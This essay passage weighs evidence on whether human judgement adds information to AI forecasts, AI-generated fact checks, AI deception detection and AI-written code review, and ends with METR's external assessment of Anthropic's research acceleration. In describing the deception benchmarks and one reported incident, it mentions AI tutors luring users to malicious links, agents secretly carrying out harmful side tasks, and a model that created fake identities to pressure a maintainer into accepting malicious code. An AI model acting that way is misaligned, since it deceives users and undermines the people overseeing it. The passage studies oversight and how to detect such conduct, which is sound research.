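Using a market to represent human judgement also sets a high standard. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), an average of language models had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of a prediction market, although earlier research had found such averages about as accurate as a human crowd. The earlier crowd consisted of volunteers who each forecast once, whereas traders keep responding to news and to one another. Evidence that a market adds information to an AI's forecast therefore does little to show whether a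 single professional would.

Studies that put people and AI agents in the same market address that question more directly. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Markets with both human and AI traders did at least as well as markets with only AI traders, except in marketing and education.

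Byun and Wilder reached a more pessimistic result on ForecastBench. They found a correlation of 0.96 between human errors and GPT-5's errors, and almost no gain from combining the two sets of forecasts. But the human forecasts in their analysis had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by always answering 50 per cent, so something probably went wrong in matching forecasts to outcomes. A high correlation between errors is also weak evidence by itself. The two forecasters in the worked example saw unrelated clues, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.81 because both errors include the same unpredictable outcome. The encompassing regression avoids this problem by using the difference between the forecasts, which cancels the outcome.

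### When each forecast already contains the other

All of this assumes that the AI forecast does not draw on human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can pick up market probabilities from its training data or from a web search. A model that copies the market will match its accuracy, and the market will add nothing to the model in the regression, even though the model depends on the traders for its forecasts.

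This may explain the result for 76 questions in the table, where the market price got a weight of only 0.14 and adding it made the AI's score slightly worse. Alur and colleagues report that their system scored 0.085 on these questions without the price and 0.075 with the price in its instructions. The forecasts in the regression also scored 0.075, so they were probably made with the price. If so, the small weight means only that adding the price again provided no new information.

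When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the existing forecast before asking for a probability, the value of combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Analysts who want to know what each side contributes should therefore collect the forecasts separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests giving the model the market price and measuring how much the model improves on it, which is fairer than hoping the model has not seen the price.

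ForecastBench gives its main entrants a market price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due. Dominus compared 527 entrants with the price on the due date and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. An entrant that does worse than the price may still add information to it. Thirty-nine superforecasters, who had also seen the older price, scored 0.083 on 57 questions, against 0.100 for the price on the due date (lower is better). If that lead is real, their forecasts should get more than half the weight in a combination with the price, but the lead is based on very few questions.

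Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) gives an example of how people might forecast better than a market price. It describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts of a central bank decision when news moved the market, and who turned out to be right. An AI that follows the market would have changed its forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and a single episode is weak evidence, but a model that relies on a crowd does tend to repeat the crowd's mistakes.

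People also get information from AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts, even when its instructions made it overconfident. If professionals consult the same models that the bots use, the gap between their forecasts and the bots' shrinks, and the regression measures what professionals add after using AI, which may be what an employer wants to know. Measuring what they would notice without AI requires a forecast that they record before opening the assistant.

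Finally, forecasting datasets contain less independent information than their question counts suggest. The 1,610 questions in the AIA study came from 322 markets, each with forecasts on five dates, and the five forecasts share the same outcome or nearly the same one. If errors within a market have a correlation of 0.8, those questions carry about as much information as 1,610 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 383, independent ones. Different markets can also depend on the same event, such as a change in tariffs, which reduces the number further. With 76 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the market's weight ran from 0 to 0.58, so the data were consistent both with a market that deserved no weight and with one that deserved more than half.

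## Human raters checking AI outputs for errors and deception

AI companies pay people to check what AI systems produce. A rater may judge whether a sentence is true, whether an assistant is deceiving its user, or whether an agent is about to do something dangerous. Developers use these judgements to train models and to measure how safe they are. Raters usually work from the same text that a model could be given to check, so, like the radiologists, they have little or no private information. The practical question is whether their answers add anything to a particular model's output.

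Older research on combining people with AI is discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the losses were in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains. Combinations tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, found a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons.

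People in these experiments may have followed the AI's bad advice or overridden its good advice. Three newer studies of AI oversight avoid this problem by also collecting answers from people who had not seen the AI's answers.

### Asking people when the model is unsure

A simple way to combine human and AI judgments is to keep the AI's answer when it is confident and ask people otherwise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this for judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences by searching the web and weighing the evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. People recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, checked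 the same sentences without seeing the AI's work.

The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right about 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Letting the raters decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. When raters could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

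These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 62 per cent because it worked well on the same sentences. Raters from earlier rounds could also take part in the round with evidence, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved enough to bring the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent, and showing them evidence no longer helped. The correct answers came from trained fact-checkers, which raises the same concern as using radiologists' judgments to grade other radiologists.

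The method helped much less in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts, logic puzzles and deception. On 952 test items, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the raters 49.9 per cent. The best routing rule reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items. The researchers estimate that the study had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting a gain that small. A useless rule would pass the same test about 5 per cent of the time, so we can't tell from this result whether the rule helped slightly or not at all.

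The largest of the three studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), focuses on safety. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Raters working alone were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time.

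| Study | Model | Items | Model alone | Raters alone | Routed by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,957 | 65.3% | 62.5% | no gain on average |

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, model and type of rater. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than using whichever was better, the raters or the model. One of the rules that did help chose between Sonnet and unassisted raters by their confidence. It beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points over all 3,163 test items, but almost all of the net gain came from two sets of factual questions.

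Routing by confidence requires a model that is less confident when it is wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about were 15 per cent of the total but contained nearly half of its errors. On Xu and colleagues' 306 deception items, the model's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its errors no better than chance (AUC about 0.50). Recalibration can't fix this, because rescaling the confidence scores doesn't change how they rank the answers.

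A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. In the safety study, raters often refused dangerous household tasks that Sonnet accepted. In 39 of these cases, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs, so a rule based on its consistency kept that answer.

### Deception and unsafe agents

The safety tasks require very different judgments. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or hand over a researcher's email address. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be arguing for a false answer. SHADE-Arena contains records of agents doing office work, and some of the agents secretly carry out a harmful second task. The task in Liar's Bench is to judge whether an AI's last message is deceptive, and in SafeAgentBench it is to judge whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse.

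| Task | Study | Test items | Raters right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Xu and colleagues | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Xu and colleagues | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Xu and colleagues | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| SHADE-Arena | Shi and colleagues | 106 | about 60% | 68.9% |
| Liar's Bench | Shi and colleagues | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | Shi and colleagues | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% |

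The model is GPT-5-mini in the first three rows and Sonnet in the others. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did better than Sonnet on SafeAgentBench (83.6 per cent) and worse on Liar's Bench (42.6 per cent).

Raters and models sometimes caught different problems. In Hidden Agenda, the raters caught tutors trying to get an email address when GPT-5-mini did not, and GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links that the raters missed. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because most people have met someone who was friendly in order to get something, and few have much practice judging web addresses.

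Some of the low scores may be due more to the answer keys than to the raters. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive if the agent completed its secret task, and as innocent if it did not. A rater who flagged a failed sabotage attempt would therefore be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a transcript labelled innocent in which the agent had leaked data. In Xu and colleagues' set, 71 of 106 transcripts counted as deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been right 67 per cent of the time, far more often than the raters were.

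Hidden Agenda has a different weakness. To create innocent conversations, the researchers cut real ones off before any deception began and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the rest. A judge could in principle detect the change in style rather than the deception.

### Disagreement when the model is right and when it is wrong

None of the three studies ran a conditional independence test, but their figures allow a rough substitute. In a task where the model labels each item "safe" or "unsafe", the null hypothesis implies that raters disagree with the "safe" labels equally often whether those labels are right or wrong, and likewise for the "unsafe" labels. If raters disagree more often with the wrong labels within either group, they are adding information.

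In the pooled figures from Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the items, and unassisted raters corrected 36.7 per cent of those errors. Raters were wrong and Sonnet right on 15.5 per cent of all items, so raters contradicted about 23.7 per cent of Sonnet's correct answers. They therefore seem to have disagreed with Sonnet more readily when it was wrong. This calculation is only illustrative and could mislead in several ways.

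Only about half of the items clearly have two possible answers. With more than two, a rater can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Someone who guesses at random among four answers adds no information, but corrects 25 per cent of the model's errors and contradicts 75 per cent of its correct answers. Equal rates are therefore the right benchmark for an uninformative rater only on two-answer tasks. On other tasks, comparing the two rates makes raters look less informative than they are.

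Mixing the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model calls 100 agents safe and is right about 60 of them, and calls another 100 unsafe and is right about 90. A rater who says "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, disagrees with all of the "safe" verdicts and none of the "unsafe" ones. This rater disagrees with 80 per cent of the model's errors (40 of 50) but only 40 per cent of its correct answers (60 of 150).

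Pooling tasks hides differences between them. The published accuracies are enough to repeat the calculation for each of the four two-answer tasks. One of these, Attune, involves identifying which of two replies a user preferred.

| Task | Test items | Sonnet's errors that raters corrected | Sonnet's correct answers that raters contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 511 | 46% | 5% |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | 52% | 36% |
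| Liar's Bench | 371 | 28% | 31% |
| Attune | 412 | 36% | 45% |

Only SafeAgentBench shows a difference in the raters' favour that chance could not easily explain. On Attune, raters contradicted Sonnet somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Most of the pooled evidence comes from household robots, so the pooled result is little help in judging whether raters can detect deception.

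The raters' advantage on the robot tasks does not seem to come from a habit of refusing. Among tasks without many steps, they refused 63 that Sonnet accepted, and they were right about 48. Refusing at random would produce that ratio only if fewer than about one in six of all the tasks were safe. A greater concern is that just 11 people supplied all the unassisted answers for this dataset, so the result is strong evidence about them but weaker evidence about raters in general.

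Opposite patterns can appear within a single dataset. Part of Liar's Bench consists of reports by AI trading agents that had received insider tips. Sonnet called 35 of these reports deceptive when the raters did not, and the raters were right about 31 of them. On the rest of the dataset, raters corrected 24 of Sonnet's errors and contradicted 48 of its correct answers. If nine in ten of all the trading reports that Sonnet called deceptive were honest, being right about 31 of 35 would not show that the raters could tell which ones were honest.

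The fact-checking data suit the comparison better, because they come from one task with two possible answers and the AI's confidence was similarly low throughout. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without assistance disagreed with the AI 61.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 28.7 per cent when it was right. This is good evidence that the raters added information to the AI's verdict, but it is not conclusive, because the rates combine sentences the AI called accurate with sentences it called inaccurate.

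For a proper test, the analyst would pair individual items from the same dataset that the model gave the same verdict with nearly the same confidence, then swap the raters' answers within pairs, as in the swap test. To claim that no available model could replace the raters, the analyst would match on several models' verdicts and scores at once. Matching on the full transcript would be as pointless as matching on the full X-ray. The analyst should also check that the result does not depend on a few raters who each answered many items. Shi and colleagues have the data for such a test but have not released the individual ratings.

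### Suggested answers and copied errors

Giving raters help from an AI can remove the differences that made them useful. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, raters chose among up to three answers proposed by Sonnet, each with a short reason, shown in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

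| Raters | Compared with | Model's errors corrected | Model's correct answers contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% |
| Shown suggested answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Unassisted | Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| Given smaller questions | Gemini | 21.8% | 10.9% |

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with suggested answers and 64.5 per cent with smaller questions. But the raters shown suggested answers corrected about 280 of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, while the unassisted raters corrected about 500. The raters shown suggestions made up for most of this difference by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right. A company that measured only its raters' accuracy would conclude that the suggestions had made little difference, though the raters had become much less useful as a check on Sonnet.

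Raters can correct a model less often and still add information. Those who worked through Gemini's smaller questions disagreed with Gemini much less often, but when exactly one of the two was right, it was the rater about 54 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. A conditional independence test might therefore still find that these raters added information. With Sonnet's suggestions, the corresponding figure fell from 45 to 40 per cent.

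Raters wrongly approved 10.3 per cent of unsafe plans for the household robot when they had no help, 18.8 per cent when they had suggested answers, and 15.1 per cent when they had smaller questions. One item from Liar's Bench shows how this can happen. An assistant had told a user that people of the user's demographic were "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument that the statement was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them accepted it. When Sonnet's top answer on Liar's Bench was wrong and the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time, although they could not see which answer Sonnet had ranked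 first.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters at random. The assistants also could not search the web, while the model versions used for comparison could do so on two datasets.

The fact-checking study gives better evidence on this point, because it divided one pool of raters into separate groups and ran the conditions over the same period. It also varied how much of the AI's work each group saw. These are the results on the 280 uncertain sentences, with the last row partly worked out from the group's overall accuracy:

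| What raters saw | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Disagreed when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | about 45% | 14% |

Raters who saw only search results and quotations agreed with more of the AI's correct verdicts without agreeing with more of its errors. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them significantly more accurate than they were with no assistance. A bonus for accurate answers did not stop raters from relying on the AI too much.

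One explanation, from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, is that people treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose that deception and honesty are equally likely until the rater sees a suspicious link, which raises the probability of deception to 75 per cent, or odds of three to one. The AI then flags the conversation because of the same link. The flag adds no new information, but a rater who treats it as independent evidence will multiply the odds by three again and arrive at 90 per cent. The effect of assistance is the value of the AI's new information minus the harm from such mistakes, so an AI that mostly repeats what raters can already see may make their judgments worse.

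Checking an answer also takes effort. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, such as by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. On tedious tasks, raters used wrong suggestions as a shortcut. Showing raters the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. The gain when it was wrong was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

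Splitting a task into parts can leave out the question that matters. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, a gardening tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In the test of this method, it gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception items.

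Better review designs may preserve more of what people know. Showing evidence without a verdict worked in the fact-checking study, at least until the raters had more practice. A company could also have raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which Shi and colleagues recommend testing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, found that AI explanations were associated with better results when people learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not. This evidence is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked interactively with an AI improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice,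 the combination gained nothing when the AI was wrong.

### Whether the remaining differences are useful

Supporters of human review can point out that people make different mistakes from models. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the correlation in correctness was 0.41 between unassisted raters and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Raters were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. For a company that already uses Sonnet and can pay for one more opinion, these figures suggest asking people rather than a second model.

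But a low correlation is weak evidence of useful knowledge, since random answers don't correlate with anything. The 12.7 per cent of items on which raters were right and Sonnet wrong is weak evidence for the same reason. If every item had two possible answers, a coin toss would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, or about 17 per cent of all items. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the coin would then give nearly 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the raters. The raters' answers plainly contain more information than coin tosses, but these figures cannot show how much of that information Sonnet lacks.

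Specific patterns, such as the raters' record on dangerous household tasks, are more convincing. A company could act on that record by sending every such task that Sonnet accepts to a person. Acting on other patterns may not require people. In CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultures around the world, several answers to a question can be true, but usually only one is. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true and only one side got the question right, the raters were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Telling Sonnet that usually only one answer is true might capture much of that advantage.

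Patterns found in one dataset may not hold in another. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues into written rules, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them to decide whether each new item should go to a person or to the AI. This did about one point worse than using the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Liar's Bench, the rules did about five points better than the AI alone but six or seven points worse than the raters alone.

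Another reason for caution about future use is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These will probably get right many of the items that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini got wrong, leaving raters fewer errors to correct. As with the newer X-ray models, only a new comparison on the same items can show whether people catch the remaining errors.

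The three studies also provide little evidence about what a better-qualified reviewer would add. Their raters were online workers, some with experience of rating AI outputs, but not specialists in fraud, computer security or AI deception. A security engineer reading the same SHADE-Arena transcripts might recognise an unauthorised transfer or a leaked password that an online worker would miss. Xu and colleagues also allowed "unassisted" raters to consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some of their answers may have been less independent than the label suggests.

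## Developers and outside evaluators judging AI systems

A rater who reads the same transcript as a model is unlikely to have information the model lacks. Software developers and outside evaluators are the reviewers of AI most likely to have such private information, because a developer may have worked on the same program for years and an evaluator may have spent weeks inside an AI company asking its staff what its data mean. The table shows what the swap test would compare for three of the judgements they make.

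| | Approving AI-written code | Predicting how a model will perform | Signing off a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | The change, the surrounding code, test results | Earlier benchmark scores, training compute, release dates | The company's risk report, public test results |
| Judgement | Approve or send back | A number, such as a score or the time saved | Risk acceptable or not |
| Outcome | Whether the change is faulty | The measured result | Whether the harm occurs |
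| Cases | Thousands | Dozens or hundreds | A handful |
| Wait for the outcome | Days to months | Hours to months | Years, perhaps for ever |
| Possible private information | How customers use the software, plans nobody wrote down | Results from unreleased models, failed experiments | Internal data, conversations with staff |

From left to right, cases become scarcer and outcomes take longer to appear, while private information probably matters more. The test is therefore easiest to run where a person is least likely to have useful private information.

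### Approving AI-written code

AI companies have a lot of code to review. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But the ordinary record of approvals and faults is nearly useless for the test, because it lacks outcomes for rejected changes. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 changes, send back 100 and approve 900, of which 30 later cause faults. Developers rewrite the 100 before anyone runs them, so every fault on record belongs to an approved change. An informative pair needs one approved and one rejected change, each with a known outcome, so this record contains no informative pairs. The reviewers would seem to have missed every fault, and the record would look the same whether the changes they sent back contained 80 faults or none.

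A company can take sound changes, plant known faults in some of them, and have a person and an AI reviewer judge them all separately. The company then knows the outcome for every change, including those the reviewers reject. The analyst pairs changes that received the same AI verdict with similar confidence, and swaps the human verdicts within each pair.

As with the raters, the person has to object more often to faulty changes that the AI approved than to sound changes that it approved. Counting the bugs that the person caught and the AI missed would not be enough, because someone who objects at random also catches some.

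Planted defects have their own drawback, because they are always visible in the code. A developer's advantage may come from knowing things that the code doesn't show, such as that one large customer relies on undocumented behaviour, or that the team will drop a certain database next month. A change can pass every test and still be wrong for such a reason. If the developer added nothing in a trial with planted defects, that would be evidence that they read code no better than the AI, but the trial would have left out most of what only they could know.

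To capture that knowledge, a company could ask a second developer to estimate the chance that each real change will cause trouble, and withhold the estimate from the people deciding whether to approve the change. The company would have to wait months for outcomes and would sometimes ship a change that the second developer distrusted. That may be acceptable for changes to the layout of a settings page, but hardly for changes to a payment system.

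A reviewer's good record on honest mistakes also may not carry over to code whose author is trying to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic has described such a case, which appears in a note beside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. A human maintainer might become suspicious because several strangers suddenly took an interest. Their interest is private information if the AI reviewer sees only the code. The maintainer might also give in to pressure that never reaches the AI reviewer.

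### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known evidence on developers' judgement concerns how much AI helps them, not whether they can spot faults. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks, in projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly determined whether the programmer could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

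Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Doing the work barely corrected their estimate, perhaps because someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

Forecasts can be badly wrong on average and still contain information. If the programmers were right on average about how long tasks take without AI, multiplying all their forecasts for tasks with AI by about 1.57 (1.19/0.76) would remove the average error. The swap test ignores an error that is the same for every case. Take two tasks with actual times y₁ and y₂ and forecasts ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. Swapping the forecasts changes the total squared error by

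2(y₁ − y₂)(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

which depends only on differences. Suppose that two similar tasks took two and four hours, and the programmer had forecast one and two. Swapping raises the total squared error from 5 to 9. If the forecasts had been six and seven hours, it would rise from 25 to 29. The second pair of forecasts is much worse, but the swap does the same damage, because both pairs put the tasks in the right order by the same margin.

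To apply the test to this trial, an analyst would pair tasks that had similar recorded details and that the same programmer did under the same condition (with or without AI), then swap the time forecasts within each pair. The 246 tasks allow at most 123 pairs. Nearly all of them would be informative, since two tasks rarely take exactly the same time, whereas only about 4 per cent of the pairs of emergency patients were. We cannot tell from the averages of 24 and 19 per cent whether the individual forecasts would pass.

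Predicting how long a task will take is also different from predicting how much AI will help with it. Nobody can observe the help on a single task, because the programmer does it only once. But since chance decided when AI was available, an analyst can compare groups of tasks. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of tasks in each group:

| What the programmer expected | Average time with AI | Average time without AI |
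|---|---|---|
| AI will save a lot of time | 90 minutes | 100 minutes |
| AI will save a little time | 150 minutes | 100 minutes |

In this example, AI slows the programmers down by 20 per cent overall, though they expected it to speed them up. They still know which tasks to give it, and they would save 10 per cent on the first group of tasks by using AI only for those. A manager who looked only at the average error in their predictions would ignore their useful advice on where to use AI.

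### Speed-ups that measure different things

The tools in the 2025 trial are now very old, so the slowdown it found is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. But people still have difficulty judging their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, and described such surveys as flawed mainly because respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It also asked respondents for a prediction for March 2027. Scoring that prediction would require measuring the real effect, probably with another randomized trial.

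In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier that year, the essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times. METR estimated that, in October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

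These numbers look contradictory, but they describe different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how a doubling of progress could require something like a tenfold speed-up of researchers:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
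2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Assume that the output of research is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). To raise output by a factor s without extra computing power, labour must rise by s², which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes more labour again, perhaps 10 times.

The result is close to the polls' figure of 12 times. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because the assumptions are rough and the polls could be as inflated as the programmers' estimates in 2025. The comparison does show that an evaluator has to say exactly what a forecast refers to before anyone can score it, because a perfect forecast of how fast researchers work would look badly wrong if scored against how fast the models improve.

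### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. A passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds details of individual stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results.

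For an outsider judging how fast Anthropic is moving, the features X are whatever the company has published. Most of what METR saw was private information, U, such as the date an unreleased model became available to most employees. Outsiders see only launches, so they can't know that a stronger model is already helping to build the next one. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models make this hard to believe. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

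Interviews can supply information that no dataset contains. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress, which would make AI a smaller factor. Someone with only the benchmark scores could not weigh these explanations against each other.

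Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies such access in similar terms. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that material and publish their conclusions. Its stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access a month earlier for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which was more complete than the public one, and could not check it against the underlying data.

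Whether METR had private information depends on which data the test holds fixed. METR knew a great deal beyond the public record but much less beyond Anthropic's own files, because it saw only a selection of them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. During the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. An AI system with access to all the company's data would be to METR what an image classifier is to a radiologist who reads the same X-ray. METR could still contribute by interpreting the data better, or by drawing on its own tests and its work at other companies.

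### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarizes it, the company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

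According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

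Anthropic's later statement that it had met the threshold should not count as the outcome for testing METR's judgement. Anthropic made the statement in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published. It based the statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, whereas METR's judgement was about July. Anthropic may also have been responding to METR, in which case the judgement helped bring about the statement that appears to confirm it.

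More data may not settle the matter either, because an outcome has to be more certain than the judgements scored against it, and the acceleration estimates are not. METR's main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It gives an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's overall judgement was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

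Opinions within METR also differ. Kwa used Anthropic's published code figures to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's researchers, and notes that others at METR disagree with the result. Cotra, who also works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had access to U only through her colleagues' published conclusions. An evaluator's private information normally reaches the public this way, which works only to the extent that the public can trust the evaluator.

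### Five reviews

METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Five cases make at most two pairs, and a single assessment makes none. If both pairs were informative and METR had ordered both correctly, the p-value would be 1/4, because an evaluator with nothing to add would do as well one time in four. Counting ties as half, as the swap test does, would lower it to 1/8, so even a perfect record could not reach the usual 5 per cent level. The reviews are also far from identical, since some concern sabotage or misalignment and others the automation of research.

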